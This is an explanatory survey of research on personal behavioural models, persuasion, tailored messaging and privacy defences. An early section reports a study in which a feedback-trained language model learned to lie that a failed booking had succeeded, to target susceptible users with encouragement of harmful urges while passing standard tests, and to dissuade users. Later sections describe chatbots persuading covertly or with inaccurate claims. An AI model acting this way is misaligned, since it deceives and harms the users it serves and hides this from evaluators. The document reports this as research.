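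### Language models trained to please their users

A system can also learn to steer people without anyone building a separate model of them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly had a language model talk to simulated users, collected a thumbs up or thumbs down, and trained the model to give more of the answers that users liked. Other language models wrote the users' backgrounds, played their side of the conversation and rated the answers.

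The trained model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model. At first it behaved well in almost all of the test situations, but its behavior changed after a few rounds of training. In one situation, a user asked it to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see it for themselves, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

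In another situation, simulated users told the model about harmful urges, such as a temptation to use drugs. The researchers made some users susceptible, meaning they rewarded the model for encouraging these urges, while the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them while still giving the others appropriate advice.

Training favors this behavior even when very few users are susceptible, as long as something in the conversation reveals who they are. Suppose that 2% of users are susceptible and reward only encouragement, while everyone else rewards only sound advice. A model that gives everyone sound advice will please 98% of users, but a model that can tell the two groups apart will please all of them.

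The cues in the main experiment were fairly obvious, since the background descriptions implied that susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. The model still learned to target susceptible users when the descriptions did not call them gullible. Real people may give less consistent cues, though, and those who are susceptible may not reward harmful advice as reliably. The study is good evidence that this kind of training can produce targeting, but it cannot show how many people are susceptible or how much a chatbot would change their behavior. Williams and colleagues cite a separate study with human evaluators, in which models trained on human feedback learned to make wrong answers more convincing.

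Targeting a small group also makes the problem hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples did little to prevent the harmful behavior, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data.

Another approach was to have a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking situation, the model stopped falsely telling users that their bookings had succeeded and unexpectedly learned to talk them out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

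The model had the same weights for all users and adapted to each one through cues in the conversation. Williams and colleagues expect, though they did not test it, that the problem would be worse if a company gave each user a personal adapter, like those Omi and colleagues used to imitate chess players.

### Rehearsing against a model of someone

A person can also use a model of someone to prepare for meeting them. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) defines a *mimetic model* as an algorithm trained on a specific person's data to predict and simulate their behavior in new situations. The personal chess models are examples. A recommendation system usually isn't a mimetic model, because it responds to a person's preferences but does not act in their place.

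The paper distinguishes four roles. The *target* is the person the model imitates, the *creator* builds the model, the *operator* uses it, and the *interactor* plays against it, talks to it or watches it. One person can have several roles. If a coach builds a model of their own play for students to practice against, the coach is the target, creator and operator, and the students are interactors.

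In one of the paper's examples, a job applicant practices with a model of the interviewer. The applicant can try a boastful style, then a modest one, and find out which facts to emphasize or leave out. They might also learn that the interviewer likes baseball and bring it up in the real interview.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues argue that practicing with a model of someone differs from ordinary preparation. The model can predict how that person would respond to something new, perhaps better than a human could. The applicant can make any number of mistakes without the interviewer finding out. The applicant can also learn about the interviewer without revealing anything in return, which is usually not possible in person.

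People can already rehearse persuading someone without a model of that person. Politicians practice debates with a colleague who plays their opponent, and the opponent learns nothing from these sessions. A model could make such rehearsals much easier to arrange, including for people who don't know anyone able to play the part. This is a difference of degree, but it could matter a great deal if thousands of people could practice persuading the same person.

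How much an applicant would gain from practicing with a model of their interviewer depends on the model's accuracy. Current models of individuals are weak outside games, as Peng and colleagues found with digital twins, so the applicant would mostly be preparing for a typical interviewer.

Practicing many times does not solve this problem. An applicant who tries 100 answers and keeps the one the model scores highest will often pick one that it scores too high. Something similar may have happened in the square task, where the adversary achieved 76.4% against the network it had trained on but 70% against people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that differences between the groups of participants might also explain the gap.

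Chess is better suited to rehearsal because players leave detailed records and personal models can predict some of their mistakes. A player could have a strong chess engine play thousands of games against a model of an opponent to look for weaknesses. McIlroy-Young and colleagues say it is an open question whether this works better than studying the opponent's past games. They warn that if it does, it could give an unfair advantage to players who can get such models.

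### Individual prices and gambling offers

Many companies both record their customers' behavior and control the offers those customers see, but there is less public evidence about how they combine the two. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission published early findings on *surveillance pricing*, the use of personal data to set prices for individuals. Its staff examined documents from companies that provide pricing tools and services, and found that these tools could use data such as a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements. The staff illustrated the practice with hypothetical examples, so the findings are better evidence of what the tools can do than of how often shoppers pay different prices because of them.

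For *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), the economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra ran pricing experiments at ZipRecruiter, a website that charges employers to advertise jobs. They used a model to set prices based on what each employer had entered when signing up. They estimated that personalized prices would increase profit by 19% compared with the most profitable single price. Customers as a group would be worse off, but more than 60% of them would benefit because they would pay less.

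This is stronger evidence of a commercial effect than the laboratory studies provide, because the customers were making real purchases. But the model used facts about each business, not a record of its past choices, so the result doesn't show how much such a record would add.

A gambling company could use predictions to time its bonuses, for example by sending one when a customer seems likely to stop playing. The best-known court record is a 2025 judgment of the High Court in London about Sky Betting and Gaming's profiling of a man with a gambling problem. The court decided that case on the question of consent and did not test how much personalized marketing changes people's betting.

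### Persuasion, personalization and manipulation

A working definition of persuasion is giving someone reasons or evidence that they can evaluate. Ordinary personalization uses data about a person to help them find or do what they already want. Manipulation influences a choice by exploiting a weakness in how the person decides, or by misleading them about the situation.

One practical test is whether the influence would still work if the person understood it. A music service can explain that it recommends jazz because a listener often plays jazz, and the recommendation will be just as useful. In the square task, by contrast, a participant who knew the program was hiding rewards on the other square would have good reason to look there.

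The test is imperfect because manipulation can be open. A guilt trip, for example, can work even on someone who recognizes it. The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, but Michael Klenk, another philosopher, argues that it doesn't have to be hidden.

Influence can be manipulative even when its purpose is good. Li and Yin's altered explanations misrepresented the AI's reasons even when they helped people make more accurate decisions. A personalized price, by contrast, may be unfair without being manipulative if the seller openly explains how it was set.

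The same model can also be used to persuade or to manipulate. The job applicant might use it to learn which of their real achievements matter most to the interviewer, which would help them persuade. It would be manipulation if they pretended to love baseball because the model predicted that this would appeal to the interviewer.

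## Whether tailoring a message to a person makes it more persuasive

Influencing people through rewards and timing requires control over what happens to them. Most advertisers and campaigners control only what they say, so they need to know whether information about the recipient can make their message more persuasive. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes three kinds of tailoring: telling recipients that a message was made for them, showing them information about themselves, and choosing content that suits them. Experiments on persuasion mostly test the third.

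### Three effects and the comparison each one needs

Discussions of personalized persuasion often run together three effects, each of which requires a different comparison:

| Question | Message being tested | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Does the message persuade people at all? | Any message | No message, or one on an unrelated topic |
| Does matching it to the recipient help? | A matched message | An equally well-made message for everyone, from the same source |
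| Does a record of behavior help? | A message matched using the person's decision trace | A message matched using age, gender and similar facts |

Suppose a general message raises agreement with a policy by 8 points on a 100-point scale. A version matched to each reader's age and politics raises it by 8.4 points, and a version based on each reader's browsing history raises it by 8.5. A campaign could truthfully report that its behavioral targeting moved opinion by 8.5 points, even though that is only 0.5 points more than the general message achieved and 0.1 points more than matching on age and politics did.

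Two other comparisons are common and can mislead. Some studies compare a matched message with one written for the opposite kind of person, which exaggerates the benefit of tailoring if a mismatched message is less persuasive than an untailored one. Others compare an AI that has personal details with a human who doesn't, which mixes the effect of the details with any difference between AI and human persuaders.

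### Personality-matched advertising on Facebook

The best-known field evidence comes from *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), which reports three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the team selected them by pages they had liked, using earlier data on which likes go with extraversion or openness. Ads that matched the audience's personality got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or general ones.

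The 50% figure comes from a campaign for a beauty retailer, which compared matched ads with mismatched ones. About 3.1 million people saw the ads and 390 bought something, or roughly one in 8,000. At that rate, a 50% advantage means about one extra purchase for every 20,000 people. Stillwell, one of the researchers, says the study shows that a single like is enough for effective targeting. Because the campaign used so little information about each person, it cannot show what a long record of behavior would add.

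In 2018, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Matz and colleagues had not assigned ads to people at random. Facebook's software tries to show each ad to the users most likely to respond, so the people who saw a matched ad may already have been more inclined to buy than those who saw a mismatched one. Matz and colleagues replied that this was highly unlikely to explain their results.

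A better ad or a keener audience alone would not explain the results, because the advantage depended on the match between them. But Facebook chose viewers separately for each combination of ad and audience, so it could have found better prospects for the matched combinations. According to *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024), the comparison tools offered by advertising platforms still have this problem. The campaigns therefore suggest that matching helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

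Survey experiments avoid the problem because researchers decide who sees what. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024), 2,851 people in four studies each rated ten political ads. They found ads that matched their personality more persuasive. According to *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, this advantage remained even when people knew they were being targeted. Both papers measured how persuasive people thought an ad was, which is only moderately related to whether it changes their views. Simchon and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and attitudes or intentions.

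*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) also asked people how much they would pay. In one experiment, participants saw iPhone ads that an AI had written for different personalities. With the ad written for extraverts, people were willing to pay about $33 more for the phone for each standard deviation they scored higher on extraversion. This compares more and less extraverted people's reactions to the same ad, so it doesn't show whether a matched ad works better than a good general one. The prices were also hypothetical.

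### When a bad match does the work

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared matched, general and mismatched messages. The researchers sorted participants into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity, then showed each person six short appeals for cancer charities. People and GPT-4.5 had each written appeals of all three kinds. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

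In the second of two experiments, 642 participants rated the persuasiveness of the AI's appeals on a seven-point scale. The averages were 4.93 for matched appeals, 4.94 for general ones and 4.55 for mismatched ones. The 0.38-point gap between matched and mismatched appeals came entirely from the harm done by a bad match, but without the general appeals for comparison, it would have looked like a benefit of matching. That harm may be unusually large here, because the mismatched appeals targeted someone who differed from the reader in all four respects.

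The results for donations were different. In the second experiment, matched appeals each received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for general appeals and 11.0% for mismatched ones. In the first experiment, matched appeals did not raise significantly more than general ones. The second experiment does not show that matching increases total giving, because the six charities were competing for the same ten cents.

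*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which matching a system's manner to the user's personality improved people's opinion of the system but did not make it more persuasive.

### Debates with a model that knew a few facts

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 820 people held short debates against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received personal details about the participant, such as gender, age and political affiliation. Each condition had 150 debates, and participants rated their agreement with the topic before and after debating.

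People who debated GPT-4 when it had personal details about them had 81.7% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view than people who debated another human. The version of the study published in 2025 had 900 participants and gave almost the same figure, 81.2%. When GPT-4 didn't have the details, the odds were 21.3% higher than with a human opponent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human opponents did no better with the details than without them.

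An 81.7% increase in the odds of agreement means a much smaller percentage increase in the number of people who agree. If 30% of people would reach a certain level of agreement after debating a human, these figures imply that 34% would after debating ordinary GPT-4 and 44% would after debating GPT-4 that had their personal details.

The 81.7% also includes the difference between GPT-4 and a human. Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 isolates the benefit of the details, and gives 1.817/1.213, or odds about 50% higher. Only the personalized version significantly outperformed humans, which *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) takes as a sign that personalization was crucial. But this doesn't establish that the two versions differ from each other. If the comparison between them is about as uncertain as the comparisons with humans, the gain could plausibly be anywhere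 from about 4% to 117%. The debates are therefore evidence that tailoring helps, but they don't show whether the benefit is very small or large.

### The largest test

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with enough participants to measure small differences. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue, and rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes and moved people about nine points further toward the model's position than the control group moved. One month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

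The team tried three kinds of personalization. In the simplest, the model received the person's initial rating and their written explanation of it. In another, the team trained models on conversations labeled with participants' views and nine facts about their background and politics. In the third, a separate *reward model* used the same information to predict which of several possible replies would persuade that person most. On average, personalization added 0.43 points, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than one point. Other changes mattered more:

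| Change to the model | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalization | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.59 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a general reward model (open models) | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

These points measure movement on an agreement scale, so 0.43 points does not mean that 0.43% of people changed sides. The advantage of the other methods over personalization depends on the model. On commercial models, which companies had already trained extensively, the reward model added only 0.63 points, not much more than personalization did.

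The number of factual claims best explained the differences in persuasiveness. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion, so the effect of personalization was roughly equal to the difference associated with one or two more claims. The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. Still, the inaccuracy itself did not seem to persuade people, since telling another model to invent information did not significantly increase persuasion.

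Later work also suggests that the amount of information affects persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems beat champion debaters and professional canvassers. After coaching, the experts could match the AI only when its replies were limited to human speed and length. An AI also raised nearly three times as much for a charity as professional fundraisers did. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.2% of shoppers chose a sponsored book when a chatbot actively promoted those books, far more than when it only displayed them first. Both studies are strong evidence that AI can persuade, but neither isolates the effect of tailoring.

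The gain from personalization may have been small because people reveal what matters to them in conversation, and even a model with no advance information can respond to it. The experiment therefore measured what personal data added to a model that was already adapting to each person. This may not be the whole explanation, though. In 2024, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 write single political messages for 8,587 people, with no conversation, and messages that used the reader's personal data were not significantly more persuasive than general ones.

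### What a longer record might add

Most of these experiments used a few facts about each person. A company with years of records of someone's purchases or conversations might learn which appeals have worked on them. *MERIT* (2026) describes an agent designed to do this. For each persona, the agent stores past conversations, the strategies that succeeded, the current level of trust and how that persona negotiates.

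A 2023 paper by Ben Tappin and colleagues provides the closest evidence on whether more data helps. They tested a set of political ads in advance, then used machine learning to choose the best ad for each kind of person. In the first of two studies, this method was at least 70% more persuasive on average than simpler strategies, though mainly on one of the two issues tested. Choosing ads by several personal characteristics worked no better than choosing by one. Tailoring can therefore make messages much more persuasive, but may need very little data to do so.

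*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of giving a chatbot conversation history, but not whether this helped it persuade people of an assigned view. Over five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. One version had summaries of the person's earlier sessions, another had a profile from a detailed questionnaire, and a third had no personal information.

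On the first day, people were 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations less inclined to take advice from either personalized version than from the ordinary one. The memory version had nothing to remember yet, so the gap probably came from its instructions to personalize. The gap narrowed over the week. In a final task, people who had used the memory version accepted slightly more of the AI's plausible suggestions than people who had used the ordinary one, but no more of its impossible ones. This is weak evidence that memory increases influence, because the team did not correct the result for the number of outcomes they examined. A few days of conversation are also a much shorter record than many chatbot users now have.

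In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue against the opinions of 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets. In half of the conversations, the headsets secretly sent the chatbot the wearer's heart rate and pupil size. Before participants knew about this, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the data and 2.33 when it did not. Over the whole study, 25 of 47 conversations with the data moved people toward the chatbot's view, compared with 12 of 46 without.

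However, the chatbot without the readings also lacked the instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Those instructions may have made the other chatbot more persuasive even if the readings contained nothing useful. Giving the comparison chatbot the same instructions and another person's readings would have tested whether the person's own readings made a difference.

No published experiment appears to have compared persuasion based on a person's own long record of decisions with persuasion based on demographics alone, which is the test needed to support the strongest claims about behavioral targeting. A good experiment would use the same model and topic throughout and randomly assign people to receive messages based on no personal data, their demographics, their own record or a stranger's record. Comparing the last two groups would show whether any benefit came from knowing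 the person or just from giving the model more material.

Judging by the uncertainty in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 estimate, an experiment like theirs could reliably detect a gain from tailoring of about 0.3 points. Detecting a large gain, such as 2 points, would require only a few thousand people. Detecting a gain of 0.1 points, as in the browsing example, would require about nine times as many people as their experiment had.

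Until someone runs this test, the evidence supports two readings. The first is that tailoring matters little, because a good argument works on most people and a persuader can learn what they need to know from the conversation itself. The largest experiments favor this reading. So do Peng and colleagues' results with digital twins, where using a person's answers to 500 questions barely improved predictions of how that person would respond to something new.

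The other reading is that researchers have tested only a weak form of tailoring. They have mostly used a few facts about each person, a single encounter and political topics on which information is persuasive. A clothes shop can learn from each sale, and taste may matter more there than information. The first reading is better supported for political persuasion in conversation, but there is too little public evidence to choose between the two for a company that has dealt with the same customer for years.

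### Small gains across millions of people

Suppose a campaign has a message that changes the vote of one in every 100 people who read it. Hackenburg and colleagues' 0.43 points was about 5% of the total persuasive effect, and their instruction to use facts added 27%. If votes respond in the same proportions, the campaign could expect these results:

| Message | Readers | Votes changed per 100 readers | Votes changed |
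|---|---|---|---|
| General | 10 million | 1.00 | 100,000 |
| Tailored | 10 million | 1.05 | 105,000 |
| General, with more facts | 10 million | 1.27 | 127,000 |
| Tailored, with half the reach | 5 million | 1.05 | 52,500 |

No reader would notice the difference between a 1% and a 1.05% chance of changing their vote. But the extra 5,000 votes could decide a close election, and a language model can tailor each message very cheaply. A campaign that already has the data would have good reason to use it.

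However, better arguments would gain more than five times as many extra votes as tailoring. Tailored messages would also do worse than a general message if the campaign contacted only people whose data it held and this cut its audience by more than about 5%.

Errors in the data also reduce the gain from tailoring. If a correct match made a message 5% more persuasive and a wrong one made it 10% less persuasive, tailoring would help only if more than two-thirds of the matches were right. Inferences about personality from likes may not be that accurate.

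Users decide what to talk about with a chatbot, which seriously limits its chances to persuade them on a particular topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot for eight weeks. For some voters, the chatbot secretly argued against their position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot during that period and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

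The secret version moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. The secret version mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features that encouraged users to discuss economics. Rarity doesn't fully explain the gap, since the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who encountered the argument because of the secret instruction, perhaps because a brief aside is less persuasive than a full discussion.

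The study did not test tailoring, because participants in every group could import information from their previous AI system. If tailoring made the secret version 5% more persuasive, it would add less than 0.002 standard deviations, while getting someone into an open conversation would add more than 0.3. Having the secret version raise the subject more often might make it more persuasive, but even the restrained version tested made users slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

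Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong results in experiments have not led to visible persuasion in everyday life. This lack of visible persuasion is weaker evidence than the field experiment, because outsiders would struggle to notice a chatbot shifting people's views by a few hundredths of a standard deviation. Velez and colleagues caution that an effect of this size could matter in a close election. A company whose chatbot already talks with most voters would not have to pay to reach them, so even a small gain from tailoring could be worthwhile.

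## What limits identification and prediction

People who don't want to be recognized can change how they act. Companies can make the records they store less precise, delete what a model has learned about someone, or restrict who may query the model. These measures can all make identification harder, but many work much less well against an analyst who knows about them and adapts.

### Disguising behavior

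A chess player with two accounts could make them harder to link by using different openings on each. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that different openings can make one player's games look as different as two people's, but they did not measure how much this would lower accuracy. The player would have to learn and maintain a second set of openings, and would also have to play differently as Black, since the finding covers only games as White.

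Software can disguise typing with less effort. Monaco and Tappert (2016), in *Obfuscating Keystroke Time Intervals to Avoid Identification and Impersonation*, tested a program that holds back each key press and release for a random time without changing their order. The table shows how often a classifier still identified the typist:

| Text | People | No delay | Average delay 26 ms | About 125 ms | About 880 ms |
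|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short passphrase | 110 | 55% | 41% | 16% | 11% |
| Copied sentences | 101 | 86% | 79% | 53% | 44% |
| Free writing | 127 | 71% | 62% | 36% | 28% |

Typists would not notice the shortest delay, but it protects them least. The longest delay makes text appear almost a second late, and the classifier still recognizes 44% of people copying sentences. This was a demanding test of the disguise, because the classifier had been trained on disguised typing. Monaco and Tappert warn that the only person using such a program would be easy to spot.

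Simple noise is even less effective at preventing identification from body motion in virtual reality. *Effect of Data Degradation on Motion Re-Identification* (2024) reports that adding noise, lowering the frame rate, rounding the values or tracking only one dimension still left identification at 100% when the system had a whole session of data.

*Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization* (2023) describes a network that changes how a person moves while preserving what they are doing. One model classifies whether two clips show the same action, and another classifies whether they show the same person. The masking network is trained so that the first model matches the masked clip to the original and the second does not. The network also takes 32 random numbers as input, redrawn each session to give the person a new false identity.

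The researchers tested it on 1,000 Beat Saber players, along with MetaGuard, an earlier tool that disguises measurements such as height and arm span. The table shows the highest accuracy that any of three identification systems achieved:

| Motion data | System trained on ordinary motion | System trained on disguised motion |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 96.5% | not applicable |
| MetaGuard | 81.3% | 96.3% |
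| Deep motion masking | 3.7% | 3.5% |

MetaGuard failed against the better-prepared systems because it left other features unchanged. In a separate test on 500 people, a system trained on more than three hours of data per person identified the person in 84% of 30-second clips from the rotation of one hand alone.

Masking players' motion changed their scores by only 0.7% on average, but it moved their cuts by about 6.5 centimeters relative to the center of the block. That shift could be unacceptable in remote surgery or competitive gaming. The results cover one game, and there is no proof that masking would defeat a new kind of identification system. Software can also tell masked motion from natural motion almost perfectly, so the use of masking is easy to detect.

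Masking also can't protect someone from the headset maker, which receives the original motion. Only a disguise that acts before the sensors record anything can do that, such as footwear that changes a person's walk. In *SoK*, Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 papers on motion-privacy defenses and found only three of this kind. Of the 50 papers, 26 tested their defense only against attackers unaware of it, and just five reported results for both unaware and adaptive attackers. Many published success rates for these defenses are therefore probably too high.

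### Why removing names and adding noise leave the pattern intact

Removing a person's name from a record still leaves what they did. McIlroy-Young and colleagues removed players' usernames when they built their personal chess models, but this offers limited protection because the same games remain public under those usernames.

Adding noise to locations hides where someone was at a particular moment, but hides their routine much less well. Suppose a phone adds a random error averaging 600 meters to each location it records. One recorded visit to the person's home reveals little about their address. But if the errors are independent, the average of the locations recorded over 100 visits will typically be about 65 meters from the home.

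Tournier and de Montjoye added this kind of noise to the phone records of half a million people and ran their profile-matching model again:

| Average error added to each location | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| 100 meters | 78% |
| 600 meters | 71% |
| 2,000 meters | 59% |

The first two noise levels span the range researchers typically use. At the highest level, one location in 20 is off by more than 4.7 kilometers. For comparison, an average New York City ZIP code covers the same area as a circle with a radius of 1.3 kilometers. Data this noisy would be of little use for studying neighborhoods, but the model would still identify most people.

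Even missing data can reveal a routine. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (Primault, Boutet and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of San Francisco taxis in which researchers looked for places where a driver's GPS was off for hours. They inferred a plausible home area for 20 of 90 drivers.

### Changing pseudonyms

Another protection is to replace each person's code number regularly, so that nobody can follow one record for long. Energy companies do this with data from smart meters, which record a household's electricity or gas use at short intervals.

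Cretu, Rusu and de Montjoye (2024), in *Re-pseudonymization Strategies for Smart Meter Data Are Not Robust to Deep Learning*, tested whether changing households' pseudonyms prevents their records from being linked, using data from the British supplier EDF. They trained a neural network to condense a week of hourly readings into 32 numbers that change little from week to week for the same household but differ between households. To match a new pseudonym to the old one, they looked for the most similar record from the previous period.

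| Households | Data | New pseudonym | Correctly linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,139 | Electricity | every week | 54.5% |
| 5,139 | Electricity and gas | every week | 73.4% |
| 5,139 | Electricity | every four weeks | 84.2% |
| 67,309 | Electricity | every week | 29.2% |

The network was almost as accurate on households it had not trained on, linking 52.2% of them in a pool of 5,139. An attacker could therefore train it on one set of households and use it on another.

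Changing pseudonyms still offers some protection. Earlier research showed that a household's total consumption for a month, which appears on its bill, is almost always enough to find its record. If pseudonyms change weekly, an attacker with a monthly bill would have to link four weeks in a row, which takes three correct matches. Cretu and colleagues put the chance of this at 0.545³, or about 16%, well above the 5% limit that a United Nations data-sharing platform uses. The same calculation for 67,309 households gives only 2.5%. The true figures may be higher, because a household with regular habits is probably easy to link every time.

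More frequent changes would offer more protection but would make the data less useful. Even weekly changes prevent researchers from following a household over time. Rounding involves a similar tradeoff. Keeping two significant digits barely affected the network, while keeping only one reduced its accuracy on electricity data from 54.5% to 30.0%. But with one digit, most readings become 0, 0.1 or 0.2 kilowatt-hours, too coarse to show whether an energy-saving program had cut consumption by a few percent.

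### Differential privacy for whole people

Differential privacy takes another approach, limiting how much any published result can depend on one person. It does this by adding calibrated randomness to the result. In the version for whole people, defined in *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025), D and D′ are two datasets that are identical except for one person's records. A randomized procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

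Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Changing everything one person contributed can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. If ε is 0.1, this limit is about 1.1, so the result reveals very little about the person. If ε is 10, the limit is about 22,000, so the guarantee provides almost no protection.

Many systems protect single records instead, so that D and D′ differ in one trip or one purchase. This protection is much weaker for a decision trace, which contains many records from one person. Suppose a person has 100 records, each with a guarantee of ε = 0.1. Changing one record can multiply the probability of an output by at most e^0.1, but changing all 100 can multiply it by up to e^10, or about 22,000. A guarantee that looks strong for each record can therefore leave the person almost unprotected.

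Google shared combined movement data from 300 million Google Maps users with researchers, who said the data would improve an attacker's certainty that someone was included by at most about 16% over a random guess. In *On the difficulty of achieving Differential Privacy in practice*, Houssiau, Rocher and de Montjoye (2022) objected that this guarantee applied to each trip and not to each person. They calculated that an attacker's certainty would probably exceed 90% for a typical user. For one such user, who made 32 different trips in a week, it would reach 95.4%. In their reply, Bassolas, Barbosa-Filho and colleagues (2022) describe the data as highly aggregated. Aggregation makes the data harder to misuse, but the guarantee still applies only to each trip.

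Some systems instead protect everything a person does within a limited period, such as a day. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) explains that this keeps the guarantee from weakening with every new release. But an attacker can combine releases from many days to infer a person's habits, because habits repeat from day to day.

Protecting all of a person's records requires more noise than protecting a single record, because the noise has to hide the most that any one person could have contributed. Systems therefore often cap the number of records per person. *Click Without Compromise* (2024), for example, describes keeping only a user's first k records. If a city publishes the number of visits to a station, counts at most 100 visits per person and sets ε to 1, the standard method adds an average error of 100 visits. An error of that size hardly matters in a total of 100,000,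 but it would make a count of one person's visits useless.

For the same reason, differential privacy is poorly suited to personal services. As *Differentially Private Matrix Completion Revisited* (2017) points out, it would prevent a person's recommendations from depending strongly on their own preferences. Suppose a music service suggests one of ten genres and treats them all alike. With ε = 1, it could suggest a listener's favorite at most 23% of the time, because each of the other nine genres must be at least 1/e times as likely as the favorite.

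A common compromise is *joint* differential privacy, which limits what one person's data can reveal to others but lets the service use that data freely for the person's own recommendations (*Private Alternating Least Squares*, 2021). *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning* (2022) describes one design in which users receive shared information that meets the privacy guarantee and combine it with their own data to build a personal model. Joint differential privacy protects people from other users, but not from a company that can see their recommendations or personal model.

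NIST, the US standards agency, says that the Census Bureau and large technology companies have used differential privacy successfully, but that buyers need help evaluating what software vendors promise. *Anonymization*, a 2024 review, finds that most real deployments cannot formally rule out every attack, though they may still protect people well in practice.

### Deleting a person from a model

Deleting someone's original records doesn't remove what a model has learned from them. The 2022 chess system needs a candidate's reference games only once, to calculate a vector. A company that later deletes the games can still recognize the player as easily as before, unless it also deletes the vector. Omi and colleagues' style vectors retain enough information for the shared network to imitate the player as well.

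Even then, the person's data has influenced the shared network. *Machine unlearning* aims to remove that influence without retraining the model from scratch. *Obliviate* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, explains that this is difficult because each user's interactions affect parameters that serve everyone. Removing a user's interactions can also make recommendations worse for the users who remain.

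Most unlearning methods need the data they are supposed to remove, so a company has to keep it until unlearning is finished. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) proposes a method, RELOAD, that would let a company delete the data immediately and update the model afterward.

Unlearning can also reveal the data that someone asked to have deleted. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives the example of a published total. If Alice deletes her number and the total is published again, anyone with both totals can subtract to find the number she deleted. Perfect retraining has the same weakness, because it produces the same new total.

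For behavioral stylometry, unlearning a person's games may matter less than deleting their style vector. The chess system works just as well on players it never trained on, so removing someone's influence from the shared network would probably not make them much harder to identify. Anyone with the network and about 100 games under the player's name could calculate a new vector. Deletion therefore protects people best when records of their behavior aren't available elsewhere under their name. No published test appears to measure how well a system can still recognize someone after their style vector is deleted and their games are unlearned.

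### Predicting without identifying

A model can predict fairly well without information that identifies anyone. In chess, leaving out the style vectors lowers the accuracy of Omi and colleagues' system by only 4.6 percentage points, so a company that can accept that loss doesn't need to store the vectors.

Those 4.6 points are harder to gain safely, because any advantage in predicting a particular person can also help identify them. A smaller advantage only delays identification. Under the bound in the 2020 chess paper, an analyst with half the advantage needs about four times as many moves, and an active player will eventually play that many.

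The information useful for a task does not always overlap with the information that identifies someone. In the driving study, for example, the vector that best identified drivers did not help forecast the car's movement. Deep motion masking hid most players' identities while preserving the player's action in every test clip, as measured by the model that compares actions. McIlroy-Young and colleagues leave open whether a chess system could keep the benefits of modeling individuals without being able to identify them.

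### Restricting who can ask

Companies can also keep the detailed record private and answer only limited questions about it. Google's Topics API, a proposed replacement for the cookies that track people across websites, worked this way. Each week, the browser sorted the sites a person had visited into 349 topics and kept the top five. A website could learn at most one new topic per week. The browser chose that topic separately for each site, and 5% of the topics were random.

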